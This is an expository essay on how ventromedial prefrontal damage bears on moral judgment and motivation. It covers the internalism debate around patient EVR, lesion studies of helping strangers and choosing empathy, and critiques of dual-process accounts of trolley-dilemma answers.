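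Unlike EVR, both patients reasoned poorly about social and moral problems. The University of Washington's *The Prefrontal Cortex and Moral Behavior* puts their moral reasoning at the level of ten-year-olds. Anderson and colleagues concluded that the damage had prevented them from learning moral rules, and that the result resembled psychopathy. The evidence for this was weak, because there were only two patients and no way to know how either would have developed without the damage, but a later and larger comparison supports it. According to the University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical*, people with early vmPFC damage made more self-serving judgments that broke moral rules or harmed others. One said it would be fine to lie on a résumé or to harm an annoying boss.

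Only damage in adulthood is useful for the philosophical argument that moral judgment can occur without motivation, because people with early damage have abnormal moral judgment. Their cases do suggest that EVR's good answers depended on what he had learned before 1975.

### Roskies's argument against internalism

Philosophers had long tested motivational internalism against an imaginary "amoralist", who sincerely judges that an act is right and yet has no motivation to do it. The philosopher Adina Roskies thought that neurologists had found real ones. Roskies (2003), in *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?*, called patients with vmPFC damage "walking counterexamples" to internalism. The argument runs as follows:

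1. These patients sincerely judge that they morally ought to do certain things.
2. At least sometimes, they have no motivation to do them.
3. If moral judgment necessarily brought motivation, this could not happen.
4. Therefore moral judgment does not necessarily bring motivation.

The third step follows from the meaning of "necessarily", so a single genuine case would be enough to refute internalism. The first two steps are claims about patients, and they require more than a patient who fails to do what he thinks is right. Internalists can accept that this happens often, since another desire may be stronger. Faraci and McPherson (2017), in *Ethical Judgment and Motivation*, note that the usual version of internalism requires only some motivation, perhaps too little for the person to notice. Roskies therefore needs a patient with none at all. The judgment and the missing motivation must also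 concern the same act at the same time. EVR's judgments come from interviews, but the evidence about his motivation comes from pictures, cards and his life at home.

Internalists could avoid the argument by weakening their claim, for instance by saying only that moral judgment motivates people whose brains work normally. Roskies replies that such a claim is too weak to be interesting.

### Do the patients believe what they say?

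Michael Cholbi replied in 2006 that the patients may not hold the moral beliefs they express. He accepted that they reason well, understand moral concepts and are not trying to deceive anyone. But people can reason from premises they do not believe. Someone can work out that if slavery is wrong then selling slaves is wrong too, without having any view about slavery.

Roskies, in *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs* (2006), answered that this cannot explain what the patients do. They give the same answer as everyone else to the question "Is it wrong to sell human beings?" An "if" sentence alone does not yield an answer, so they must start from something they accept. Cholbi also worried that people in experiments tend to give conventional answers. Roskies replied that this applies equally to healthy volunteers, and that the patients often behave inappropriately even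 in the laboratory, which people anxious to make a good impression would not do.

Cholbi's second argument was that actions are evidence of belief. If a man keeps saying that we should help people in need and then walks past all of them, we begin to doubt that he means it. Roskies replied that if Cholbi assumes that believing an act is right always involves being motivated to do it, he has assumed the internalism he is defending. If he assumes only that believers are usually motivated, there will be exceptions, and the patients may be among them. This reply seems to show that a patient's conduct does not prove that a belief is absent. Conduct can still be some evidence, as it is with the man who walks past.

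The third argument concerned self-knowledge. Cholbi held that people can reliably attribute moral beliefs to themselves only if they can attribute them to others, and that vmPFC patients have trouble understanding other minds. There is good evidence that they have trouble understanding others' emotions. *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* (2005) reports that 20 patients with damage involving the vmPFC were worse than healthy volunteers at interpreting nonverbal expressions of emotion, while nine patients with damage higher up and further to the side were not. But as Roskies notes, vmPFC patients pass the standard tests of understanding that another person can have a false belief. They fail at recognising a faux pas, which also requires understanding how a remark will make someone feel. Cholbi later argued that recognising emotions is itself important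 for forming moral beliefs. Neither side had a direct test of whether these patients can report their own moral beliefs.

Roskies proposes that people need the vmPFC to acquire moral concepts but not to keep or use them. In adults, the area connects moral thought to the brain systems for emotion and motivation, and damage cuts this connection. She compares the patients to people with hippocampal damage, who can't form new memories of events but still believe their old ones. Her proposal also explains why early damage impairs moral judgment and late damage mostly does not. This contrast is less sharp than it seemed in 2006, because later studies found that adults with vmPFC damage give unusual answers to some dilemmas about killing one person to save several.

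Overall, Roskies has the stronger argument. The simplest explanation for why EVR says stealing is wrong is that he learned it as a child and still believes it.

### "It is wrong" and "I ought not to"

The form of internalism that matters here is about judgments that people knowingly make about themselves. Faraci and McPherson give the example of a woman called Jane who thinks "Jane is tired" without realising that she is Jane. Similarly, someone can judge that a person in a certain position ought to repay a debt without thinking "I ought to repay this".

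Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine argued against Roskies in 2008 that the evidence that the patients judge normally comes mostly from questions about other people, such as the man whose wife is dying, or about hypothetical cases. It does not show that the patients judge what they themselves ought to do when a real occasion arises. Surveying the same literature, Jasser lists difficulty in turning abstract moral claims into first-person practical knowledge among the signs of late vmPFC damage. Jasser has found no account of the patients that specifically uses the language of "ought".

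EVR's remark that he still did not know what to do after listing the options supports Kennett and Fine, because it suggests that he never reached the judgment that should have motivated him. Damasio likewise placed the fault late in the process, at or near the point of choosing. Eslinger's question about stealing concerned EVR himself, but it asked what he *would* do in an imaginary case. The gambling task comes closer to testing a judgment about what he himself ought to do, since he was playing for himself and knew which decks were bad. Even so, knowing that a deck is bad is not quite the same as judging that one ought to stop choosing it, and neither is a moral judgment.

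This objection is a more serious problem for Roskies than Cholbi's. A patient can believe every general moral principle his neighbours believe and still fail to apply one to himself when he acts. If that is what happens, these patients are not counterexamples to internalism.

### Is the motivation really missing?

Roskies relied heavily on skin conductance for her second premise. Yang quotes her reasoning that the response is reliably present when people act on their judgments and absent when vmPFC patients fail to, so its absence is evidence that motivation is absent. This is a reverse inference from skin conductance, and it has the same problem as a reverse inference from brain activity. Loud noises, deep breaths, erotic pictures and scenes of injury all raise skin conductance, so a rise indicates that something has aroused a person but not what the person wants to do about it.

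Stephanie Leary argues that a patient can be motivated without showing a skin response. Patients show no response before taking a card from deck A, yet something must be motivating them, if only the $100, since acting without any motivation makes little sense. Kennett and Fine add that Damasio's group took the response as a sign of the emotional value a person attaches to an outcome, never as a measure of motivation.

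The flat responses in the picture experiment also do not show judgment without motivation because, as Yang observes, patients who merely watched may have formed no moral judgment. When patients had to comment on the pictures, and so evaluate them, EVR's responses returned. If skin conductance did measure motivation, EVR would have been motivated when he was most clearly judging. Roskies instead takes the returning response to show that the patients were motivated to speak, since speaking is an action. But they also had to speak about the neutral pictures, and those did not produce large responses.

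Without the skin conductance data, the evidence for the second premise is mainly how the patients live. Kennett and Fine doubt that this shows indifference to morality, since the patients don't seem malicious or indifferent to other people's rights and welfare. Jasser stresses that EVR looked after himself as badly as he looked after his family. She concludes that internalism should be a claim about everything a person thinks they ought to do, not just about morality. That doesn't rescue internalism, because someone unmoved by anything he thinks he ought to do is also unmoved by his moral judgments. But it does make it harder to say that the damage removed a specifically *moral* motive. A patient may also fail to act on a motive he still has, as when he wants to go to work but spends the day washing his hair.

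The extent of the damage adds to this uncertainty. Besides the tissue on both sides, EVR had lost the white matter in the core of his right frontal lobe, which left much of the cortex there unable to function. The vmPFC is a large area, and Schneider and Koenigs (2017) note that brain-imaging studies usually pick out much smaller regions within it. A single patient whose damage covers several of these regions cannot show which one, if any, matters for moral motivation. All twelve patients of this kind that Damasio's group had studied by 1994 showed both poor decisions and flat emotion. Because the two always occurred together, they are just as hard to separate in the group as in one patient.

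*Defending internalists from acquired sociopaths* (Leary, 2017) offers an explanation that internalists can accept. When vmPFC patients deliberate, they form weaker judgments than other people do about what they ought to do, and so have weaker motivation to do it. Their standing desires for larger and more immediate rewards then outweigh this motivation. The gambling results fit this fairly well, because they look more like the effect of a fading motive than of no motive. After a penalty, patients avoided the deck it came from, but they soon went back to the decks that paid $100 a card.

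The weakness of Leary's account is that it can explain almost any failure to act. When something stronger competes for a person's attention, faint motivation looks the same as none. A researcher could tell them apart by removing the competition, as Batson did when he let some students leave. Suppose that EVR has promised to telephone a friend and agrees that he ought to. If he is faintly motivated, he should be more likely to call when he has nothing more absorbing to do. If he has no motivation to keep the promise, having free time should make no difference, unless he wants to call for some other reason. His life history does not provide this comparison, because nobody controlled what else was competing for his attention. Researchers did not measure how much groups of such patients would do for someone else until later.

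### What counts as a judgment

The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral psychology, empirical work in* (2012) says that the patients refute strong internalism *if* they make moral judgments but lack the motivation to match. According to Yang, Roskies herself later accepted that the evidence was insufficient and too uncertain, and that Damasio's experiments were not designed to answer a philosophical question. Philosophers have made the same argument using psychopaths, and there too they disagree about whether the moral judgments are genuine.

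Better experiments might still not end the dispute. Suppose a researcher proved that EVR says "I ought to go to work", gives good reasons, would pass any test of sincerity, and has no inclination to go. Roskies would count this as a moral judgment without motivation, because she thinks understanding, reasoning and sincere assent are enough for a judgment. Other philosophers think emotion is part of moral judgment. Faraci and McPherson describe Jesse Prinz's view that moral judgments consist of emotional attitudes, which he supports with evidence that changing people's emotions can change their judgments. On that view, EVR's unfeeling "I ought" lacks part of what makes a moral judgment.

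Yang goes further and argues that internalism is a claim about what we ordinarily *mean* by such a judgment, so a rare patient who breaks the pattern is an exception that doesn't change the concept. This protects internalism from the brain evidence, but if nothing a patient does could count against the claim, it can't be used to predict what a patient will do. An employer who hears EVR say he ought to be at work by nine would still have to find out whether he is likely to turn up.

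## Measuring willingness to help after ventromedial damage

Since EVR's case, two research groups have tried to measure motivation in larger numbers of patients with vmPFC damage. A British group found that its patients were less motivated than other people to help a stranger. A North American group found that its patients were no less motivated than other people to empathise. These results conflict only if both groups mean the same thing by "motivation".

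### Squeezing for a stranger

In *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation*, Lockwood, Cutler and colleagues (2024) tested 25 patients with vmPFC damage, 15 patients with damage elsewhere and 40 people with no brain damage. Most of the patients had suffered a bleed around the brain at least two years before the test. Most earlier studies of vmPFC damage had fewer than ten patients.

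Participants first squeezed a handle as hard as they could, so that the team could adjust the task to their strength. They then chose between resting and working in 150 trials. Resting always earned one credit. Working earned two to ten credits and required a squeeze of 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 70% of the participant's maximum, held for at least one second. In half the trials the credits became money for the participant, up to £5 in all. In the other half they became money for a stranger, whom the participant had seen only as a gloved hand waving from behind a door. The stranger would supposedly never learn about the task, so participants had no reason to expect thanks. (The stranger was really an accomplice, but no participant reported doubting that their choices affected someone else.)

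The vmPFC patients earned about 27% fewer credits for the stranger than healthy people did, and 24% fewer than the patients with other damage. They also chose to work for the stranger less often than either of those groups. When working for themselves, they worked and earned about as much as the other two groups.

A study can miss a real difference, so the team calculated Bayes factors for "no difference" against "some difference". For the patients' choices to work for themselves, these were 3.6 in the comparison with healthy people and 3.1 in the comparison with the other patients. For credits earned for themselves, they were 2.1 and 3.1. If a Bayes factor below 3 is weak evidence, three of the four are only just above that threshold and one is below it. The evidence that the patients were as willing as others to work for themselves is therefore modest.

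The damage also changed how patients responded to effort, even when they were working for themselves. Across both kinds of trial, patients accepted 81% of the easiest offers, compared with 92% for healthy people, but the two groups accepted about the same share of the hardest offers (63% and 64%).

To measure how much effort put people off, the team fitted a model to their choices. In its standard form, the value of an offer is

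*V = R − K × E²*

where *R* is the number of credits, *E* is the effort and *K* is how steeply effort reduces the value. Since resting is worth one credit, working is worthwhile only if it pays more than 1 + *K* × *E²*. Doubling *K* therefore doubles the extra credits a person needs for the same squeeze. When the stranger benefited, *K* was about 2.2 times as high in the vmPFC patients as in the patients with other damage. When they worked for themselves, it was almost identical. All three groups had a higher *K* for the stranger, so healthy people favoured themselves too, and vmPFC damage widened the gap.

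When patients chose to work, they squeezed hard enough in 95% of their attempts for themselves and 87% of those for the stranger, while healthy people succeeded in about 97% of both. Weakness cannot explain the patients' gap, because the required force was the same for both recipients. Lockwood and colleagues write in their summary that the patients exerted less force for the stranger than both comparison groups did. In their detailed results, however, the difference is statistically significant only relative to healthy people, so this part of the finding may not be specific to vmPFC damage.

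Stephanie Leary has suggested that vmPFC patients have weak motives rather than none, and these results favor her suggestion. The patients often worked for the stranger, and they worked more when the pay was higher or the squeeze was easier. But nobody asked them whether they thought they ought to help, so the experiment can't show whether moral judgment can occur without motivation.

### Medial and lateral damage

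The team also examined the location of damage within the vmPFC by comparing patients with and without damage at each point in the brain. Patients with damage on the medial surface, where the two hemispheres face each other, were less willing to work for the stranger and more willing to work for themselves. Patients with damage further to the side, above the eye sockets, showed the opposite pattern when the team compared vmPFC patients with one another.

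Lockwood and colleagues call the effect of medial damage "antisocial", which seems too strong a word for choosing to rest rather than earn a stranger a few pence.

Lockwood and colleagues are careful to say that helping increased "relatively" with lateral damage. The vmPFC patients with lateral damage may have looked generous only because the patients they were compared with had more medial damage, so the result should not be read as evidence that some brain damage makes people kinder. Moore, Demeyere and colleagues (2023), in *Lesion mapping in neuropsychological research*, warn that lesion mapping cannot show that damage improves anything. Among stroke patients, for example, damage to the right hemisphere may go with better language because those patients are less likely to have damage to the language areas on the left.

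### Learning to earn money for someone else

The same research group ran another experiment in which helping took only a key press. In *Ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions disrupt learning to reward others*, Gueguen, Cutler and colleagues (2025) tested 28 patients with vmPFC damage, 21 with other damage and 124 healthy people. They recruited patients from the same database as the grip study, so the two studies probably share many participants and are not independent evidence.

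Participants repeatedly chose between two symbols, one of which won points 75% of the time and the other 25%. They had to find out by trial and error which was better. In some blocks of trials the points earned money for the participant, in others for a stranger, and in others for no one.

When playing for the stranger, the vmPFC patients chose the better symbol 57% of the time, which was not clearly better than guessing. They were more accurate when the points were worthless, so they could learn the task. Neither comparison group showed this drop in accuracy for the stranger.

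The team modelled learning as a series of corrections. After each outcome, a person's estimate *V* of a symbol's worth changes to

*V + α × (r − V)*

where *r* is the outcome and *α*, the learning rate, is how far one outcome shifts the estimate. Good outcomes shifted the vmPFC patients' estimates less when the points went to the stranger than when they went to nobody. Disappointing outcomes shifted them more when the patients were playing for the stranger than when they were playing for themselves.

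The damage may have made it harder for the patients to keep track of another person's rewards, however much they cared about them. Another explanation is that they cared less about the stranger's winnings and so paid less attention, but indifference alone doesn't explain why they learned better from points that benefited nobody.

The damage also affected learning for oneself. Both comparison groups were more accurate when playing for themselves than for nobody, but the vmPFC patients were not. Lateral damage was associated with learning less from good outcomes for the stranger than from good outcomes for oneself, so the same injury could make a patient look less generous in this task and more generous in the grip task.

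The screen showed the effort, the pay and the recipient in every trial, so poor learning can't explain the grip results. But if Gueguen and colleagues had measured only the money earned for the stranger, they could have mistaken a learning problem for a lack of concern.

### Choosing whether to empathise

There is evidence that vmPFC patients are poor at recognising other people's feelings. *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?* (Scheffer, Reber and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they also avoid trying, comparing 13 vmPFC patients with 13 patients with damage elsewhere in the brain and 16 healthy people.

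In each of 40 trials, participants chose between two decks of cards and then saw a photograph of a child refugee. If they had chosen the "feel" deck, they had to concentrate on the child's feelings and write about them. If they had chosen the "describe" deck, they wrote about the child's appearance. In a second task, they chose between judging another person's reaction to a picture and judging their own. These are the average shares of choices that went to the empathy deck:

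| | vmPFC damage | Other damage | No damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feel or describe | 47% | 44% | 37% |
| Other's reaction or own | 33% | 33% | 31% |

The team had predicted, in a plan registered during data collection, that the vmPFC patients would choose empathy less often. They did not.

With so few people, though, the study could miss a real difference. Individuals varied widely in the first task, with a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points. The smallest effect the team calculated that the study could detect corresponds to vmPFC patients choosing empathy roughly 23 percentage points less often than both other groups, or about nine fewer choices out of forty.

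The published averages and standard deviations give a 95% confidence interval for the difference between vmPFC patients and healthy people that runs from 8 points less empathy to 28 points more. In the comparison with the other patients, it runs from 13 points less to 19 points more. A strong aversion to empathy is therefore unlikely, but a moderate one is possible. If vmPFC patients chose empathy a quarter less often than the other patients, a shortfall similar to the one in credits for the stranger, the gap would be 11 points, which is within the second interval.

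Scheffer and colleagues are more confident, putting the probability of "no effect" at 99% or 100%. They used a method from Kelter's *bayesanova* (2022), which estimates the size of a difference and the probability that it falls within a range around zero treated as negligible. Their percentages are hard to reconcile with the raw figures. The vmPFC patients chose the "feel" deck 10 points more often than healthy people, a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. Researchers usually call that a small to medium effect, and groups of 13 and 16 are too small to show that the true difference is negligible.

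The comparison groups are also an unreliable standard. Earlier in the year, the same team had given the task to people with amygdala damage, in *Empathy motivation is preserved following amygdala damage* (Scheffer, Reber and colleagues, 2026). The 24 healthy people in that study chose the "feel" deck 52% of the time, compared with 37% for the 16 in the vmPFC study. That gap is larger than any between patients and comparison groups in the vmPFC study. Compared with the earlier healthy group, the vmPFC patients would have looked slightly reluctant to empathise.

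### Why the results can both be right

The grip task measured motivation as willingness to exert effort so that someone else would receive money. The card task measured it as choosing to think about someone's feelings, which did nothing for the child in the photograph. A person can squeeze for a stranger out of fairness without considering how the stranger feels, or be absorbed by a sad photograph and give nothing. The National Academies' workshop summary *Unraveling the Neurobiology of Empathy and Compassion* (2025) notes that feeling another person's emotions does not necessarily lead to helping. A vmPFC patient could therefore be unusually reluctant to work for a stranger and still choose the "feel" deck as often as other people do.

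Research on the amygdala suggests a similar separation between empathy and generosity. Scheffer and colleagues found no clear effect of amygdala damage on how often people chose empathy. *How a Tiny Brain Region Guides Generosity*, in Scientific American, describes people with damage to one part of the amygdala who were less generous than others, especially to those they were not close to. Differences in empathy did not explain this. The two groups of patients had different kinds of damage, so the comparison is only suggestive.

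Even the two card tasks may not measure the same thing. In the vmPFC study, people who chose empathy more often in one task tended to do so in the other (a correlation of 0.39), but in the amygdala study they did not (0.01).

It is also unclear how far choosing the "feel" deck reflects motivation to empathise. Participants had to take one of the decks, so they may have picked "feel" because describing photographs was dull. Healthy people rated the "feel" deck as clearly more effortful than the "describe" deck, while the vmPFC patients' ratings showed no clear difference. If empathising took the patients less effort than it took healthy people, they could have chosen it as often despite a weaker wish to do it.

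A more direct test of concern for others than the grip task or the card task would vary another person's need and measure whether a patient's help changes with it. Scheffer and colleagues describe an earlier experiment of this kind, in which participants overheard someone talking about a personal tragedy before playing a game about dividing money. People in the comparison groups gave more to partners they believed were suffering, but vmPFC patients did not. The patients may have failed to recognise the suffering, or they may have recognised it and not cared.

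### What "necessary for prosocial motivation" can mean

Lockwood's results support the claim that damage to the vmPFC makes people less willing than usual to exert themselves for an anonymous stranger's small gain. The paper's title suggests a stronger claim, that people cannot be motivated to help without an intact vmPFC, but the patients did help, and most of their attempts succeeded. They might still do a great deal for a friend or someone in danger.

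The evidence that the ventromedial damage caused the reduction is fairly good. As in most lesion studies, nobody had measured how the patients behaved before the damage. But the patients with damage elsewhere, most of whom had suffered the same kind of bleed, worked for the stranger about as much as healthy people did.

Even if vmPFC damage reduces helping, we can't infer such damage from a lack of helpfulness, because other things can impair the same process, as *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy* notes. The reduction also wouldn't show that the motive to help is located in the vmPFC. The vmPFC connects to many other areas involved in choice, and *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses* notes that damage in one place can change how distant areas work.

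It is harder to say what the damage changed. The patients may have found effort more unpleasant when it was for someone else, or they may have cared less about the stranger's money. The model cannot easily separate these. Suppose that a credit for the stranger is worth only a fraction *w* of a credit for oneself, and that effort costs *c* × *E²* whoever benefits. The offer is then worth

*w × R − c × E² = w × ( R − (c/w) × E² )*

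The fitted *K* is *c/w*, so it doubles if effort becomes twice as unpleasant or if the stranger's money becomes half as valuable to the patient. If the money had become less valuable, the patients' choices for the stranger should also have become less consistent, because less would have been at stake. The team found no clear sign of this, but with 25 patients they could have missed it.

Damage in this region may also affect how people value their own rewards. In *Dorsomedial and ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions differentially impact social influence*, Su, Garvert and colleagues (2025) found that patients with medial prefrontal damage preferred smaller, earlier payments to larger, later ones more strongly than healthy people did. Patients with damage elsewhere showed a similar preference, so this change was not specific to medial prefrontal damage.

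Another possibility is that the patients gave less attention to who would benefit. Their choices did depend on the pay and the effort, so they were not ignoring the offers.

Even if the patients cared less about the stranger's money, we would not know which ultimate motive had weakened. Healthy people might squeeze for a stranger out of kindness or fairness, or to look decent to the experimenters, who would know their choices even though the stranger would not. Roskies's point about the patients' behaviour in the laboratory suggests that they may care less about looking decent. To test this, researchers could let some participants choose in private. If healthy people then helped no more than the patients, the damage would probably have weakened the wish to look good, not concern for the stranger.

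## Moral dilemmas and the reading of emotional and utilitarian answers

Adults with vmPFC damage answer most moral questions much as other people do. Their answers differ mainly on dilemmas about killing one person to save several, and researchers have used these answers to argue about what drives moral judgment in everyone else.

In the trolley dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless you hit a switch that diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge dilemma, you can save the five only by pushing a large stranger off a bridge into the trolley's path. Most people accept hitting the switch and reject pushing the stranger, although both acts trade one life for five. Most people also accept turning the trolley when the side track loops back, so that the trolley would still reach the five if the one person's body didn't stop it. Turning the trolley then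 uses someone as a means, as pushing does, whereas the person on the original side track is merely in the way. That difference therefore doesn't seem enough to explain why people reject pushing.

Researchers call an answer "utilitarian" if it accepts the harm in order to save more lives, after utilitarianism, the theory that we should do whatever produces the most welfare overall, counting everyone equally. They call a refusal "deontological", after theories on which some acts are wrong whatever their consequences. These labels describe the answers, and a person may give either answer for reasons unrelated to the matching theory.

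### Greene's scanning study

Joshua Greene suspected that people reject pushing someone off the footbridge because the thought of it upsets them. *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment* (Greene, 2001) reported two experiments, each with nine students who judged 60 dilemmas in a scanner. A moral dilemma counted as "personal" if the act would seriously injure a particular person or group and would do more than redirect an existing threat. The footbridge dilemma was personal and the trolley dilemma impersonal. Other dilemmas, such as whether to take a bus or a train, had no moral content.

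Personal dilemmas produced more activity in the medial frontal gyrus, the posterior cingulate and the angular gyrus, all of which earlier studies had linked to emotion. Some areas linked to working memory were less active. In the second experiment, students took longer to call a personal act "appropriate" than "inappropriate", but there was no such difference for the other dilemmas. Greene concluded that students who accepted the harm had to overcome an emotional reaction against it.

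*The neural bases of cognitive conflict and control in moral judgment* (Greene, Nystrom and colleagues, 2004) developed this into a dual-process account. In this account, an emotional process quickly pushes people towards refusing to harm, while slower, deliberate reasoning favours saving more lives. The two compete in cases like the footbridge. The team found that the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the upper outer side of the front of the brain, was more active when people accepted a personal harm, and the anterior cingulate was more active when the dilemma was difficult.

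### Where the account relies on reverse inference

Greene's group inferred emotion from activity in the medial frontal gyrus and the other two areas, reasoning from activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, and conflict from activity in the anterior cingulate. All three are reverse inferences, so their reliability depends on how selectively each region responds to the process inferred from it.

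As a check, Greene had five people name the colours of emotional and neutral words, and the emotional words produced no significant extra activity in the "emotion" areas. Greene took this to show that merely reading emotional words could not explain the original result. But it also suggests that these areas were not very selective for emotion, which makes it harder to treat activity there as a sign of emotion. Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, add that researchers now discuss these areas as part of the default mode network, which is often active when people are not concentrating on a task. One study linked activity in this network to how much detail people were holding in mind, not to the emotional tone of the experience.

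The 2001 scans could not show that emotion *causes* refusals. They compared kinds of dilemma, not answers, so they could not explain why one person would push the stranger and another would not. Ambrase, Müller and colleagues (2024) note in *Distinct neural networks of task engagement and choice response* that studies of moral decisions typically compare a moral task with a control task and ignore what people chose. The 2004 study did compare answers, but according to Quinlan and Cohen, it reported no extra activity in emotion areas when people refused, and one area linked to emotion was more active when they accepted the harm.

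In 2009 McGuire and colleagues reanalysed the response times and found that accepting a personal harm was unusually slow only because of a few dilemmas in which almost everyone rejected the act. Greene largely accepted the criticism and shifted his emphasis from the contrast between personal and impersonal dilemmas to the contrast between utilitarian and deontological answers. He pointed to a 2008 experiment in which people judged dilemmas while watching for the digit 5 in a stream of numbers. As he had predicted, the extra task slowed utilitarian answers but not deontological ones. He had also thought it might make utilitarian answers less common, but it did not.

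### How vmPFC patients answered

In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (2007), Koenigs, Young and colleagues gave 50 scenarios to six patients with vmPFC damage on both sides, 12 patients with damage elsewhere in the brain and 12 healthy people. The vmPFC patients had weak skin responses to disturbing pictures and, according to clinical interviews and relatives' reports, had lost much of their empathy and guilt.

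| Scenario | Number | vmPFC patients compared with the others |
|---|---|---|
| Not moral | 18 | No clear difference |
| Impersonal moral | 11 | No clear difference |
| Personal, low conflict (abandoning a baby to avoid caring for it) | 8 | No clear difference; the patients always refused |
| Personal, high conflict (smothering a baby to save a group) | 13 | The patients accepted the harm more often |

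In the high-conflict scenarios, the vmPFC patients' odds of accepting the harm were 4.7 times those of healthy people and 5.4 times those of the other patients. These figures are imprecise because there were only six vmPFC patients, but that group accepted the harm more often in all 13 scenarios.

In the low-conflict scenarios, the patients still rejected harms such as abandoning a baby for convenience, so they had not simply become willing to approve any harm. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients lacked the usual emotional reaction and relied on rules they still knew, such as "don't harm people" and "save as many as you can". Abandoning the baby breaks the first rule and saves no one.

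This is better evidence for the dual-process account than the scans are, though it shows an effect of the damage and not directly of lost emotion. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, found the opposite pattern in patients with hippocampal damage, who refused the utilitarian option more often than other people and showed stronger skin responses. That fits the emotional explanation, but the arousal could have followed the judgment instead of causing it.

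The wording of the question also matters. Koenigs's team asked "Would you … in order to …?", and people may answer that by predicting what they would do as much as by judging what is right. EVR's case shows that the two can differ widely.

Two neuroscientists, Moll and de Oliveira-Souza, argued in 2007 that the result counted against Greene. They said the patients' damage included a frontal area to which Greene had given a role in utilitarian answers, so the patients should have given fewer of them. Greene replied that the important damage was to the middle of the frontal lobes. He said it had removed the emotional reaction that the patients would otherwise have had to overcome, and an undamaged area further to the side could still do the reasoning. This is possible, but Moll and de Oliveira-Souza objected that Greene's 2004 scans had not linked that area to utilitarian answers in difficult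 dilemmas.

### Unfair offers

Koenigs and Tranel (2007), in *Irrational economic decision-making after ventromedial prefrontal damage*, tested patients with vmPFC damage in the Ultimatum Game. One player proposes how to split $10, and the other either accepts the split or rejects it, in which case neither gets anything. The patients responded to 22 proposers and rejected offers of $3, $2 or $1 more often than the comparison groups did. This suggests that vmPFC damage does not simply reduce emotion, since the patients should then have stayed calm when treated unfairly.

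Rejecting $2 costs the responder $2 and the proposer $8, so it is a poor choice for anyone trying to maximise their own money or the total. Researchers usually attribute such rejections to anger. The patients therefore looked less emotional than other people when judging dilemmas and more emotional when playing for money.

Koenigs and colleagues' explanation is that the damage weakens social emotions such as compassion and guilt, but also makes anger harder to control when someone provokes the patient directly. Earlier studies had found both problems in such patients, so the explanation was not invented to rescue the theory. "Less emotion" is therefore too simple a description of the damage's effects, as the review *The role of social cognition in decision making* also argues.

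Another difference, according to the review, is that the game involved real money while the dilemmas were imaginary. In a 2018 experiment described by Quinlan and Cohen, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets compared a real dilemma with an imaginary one. Participants could press a button to divert a non-lethal electric shock from five mice to one. When the cages were in front of them, 16% left the five to be shocked, compared with 34% of those who read a description. People's answers to surveys, including hypothetical dilemmas, did not predict what they did with the real cages.

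### Utilitarian answers without a utilitarian motive

A person who would push the stranger may want as many people as possible to live, or may simply not mind killing him. In *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern*, Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2015) looked for signs that would distinguish these motives. In their first study, 194 people answered four personal dilemmas online. Those who accepted more of the harms scored higher on a questionnaire about psychopathic traits (a correlation of 0.29), which included items such as "I am not concerned about the losers", and were more lenient about business misconduct, such as padding an expense account (0.25). The link with reduced empathic concern was weaker and not quite statistically significant.

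These correlations are modest, so many people who accept the harm are not callous. More importantly, people who accepted more harm in the dilemmas scored no higher, and sometimes lower, on the measures of impartial concern used in later studies. According to *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, these measures included willingness to give money to people in poor countries and identification with humanity as a whole.

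An egoist can also reject the rule against killing, so rejecting it doesn't show that someone is trying to do the most good for everyone. To test for that motive, researchers could change who benefits and who dies. A person who has it should give the same answer whether the victim is a foreigner, a compatriot or a relative. *Sidetracked by trolleys* cites evidence that such details strongly affect how often people give utilitarian answers, and that ordinary people accept more harm when they would benefit from it.

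Greene, working with Paul Conway and others, replied in 2018 that these answers do reflect concern for the greater good. Part of their case rested on process dissociation, a method for separating two inclinations that a single answer mixes together. Let *U* be the probability that a wish to save more lives settles a person's answer, and *D* the probability that an aversion to harm settles it if *U* does not. When harming one person would save more lives, the person refuses with probability

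*(1 − U) × D*

When the harm would do no overall good, both inclinations favour refusing, and the probability is

*U + (1 − U) × D*

*U* is therefore the difference between the two refusal rates. Suppose Anna and Ben each refuse 40% of the harms that would save more lives. Anna refuses 90% of the pointless harms, which gives her a *U* of 0.5 and a *D* of 0.8. Ben refuses only 50% of the pointless harms, so his *U* is 0.1 and his *D* is about 0.44. They look equally utilitarian on the usual test, but Ben's willingness to accept harm mostly reflects a weaker objection to it.

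This is a good reason not to treat everyone who would push the stranger as callous. It could also explain why Kahane and colleagues found no link with impartial concern, if people like Anna and people like Ben cancelled each other out. But the link was still missing when they controlled for antisocial tendencies. Even a high *U* shows only that someone's answers depend on how many people are saved, not that they want everyone's welfare for its own sake.

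The dilemmas themselves are also a problem. Koenigs's team had sorted personal dilemmas into high and low conflict by how people reacted to them. Kahane and Shackel (2008) objected that a study of utilitarian judgment should classify dilemmas by their content. Five professional philosophers examined the team's scenarios and found that fewer than half of the moral ones offered a choice between a utilitarian and a deontological option.

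### The 2025 critique

Quinlan and Cohen argue that most tests of the dual-process account assume the account is true. Researchers who count every "push" as the product of utilitarian reasoning assume that people reason in only the two ways the theory describes, that each way always produces one particular answer, and that nobody makes mistakes. If half of a group would push and half would not, the split could equally mean that there were two kinds of reasoner or that everyone was guessing. Process dissociation has a similar weakness, because it also assumes which answer each inclination produces.

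These requirements seem too strict. An answer can be evidence of a way of reasoning without proving it, just as activity in a brain region can be evidence of a mental state. But to know how strong the evidence is, researchers would need some way besides the answers to tell how a person had reasoned.

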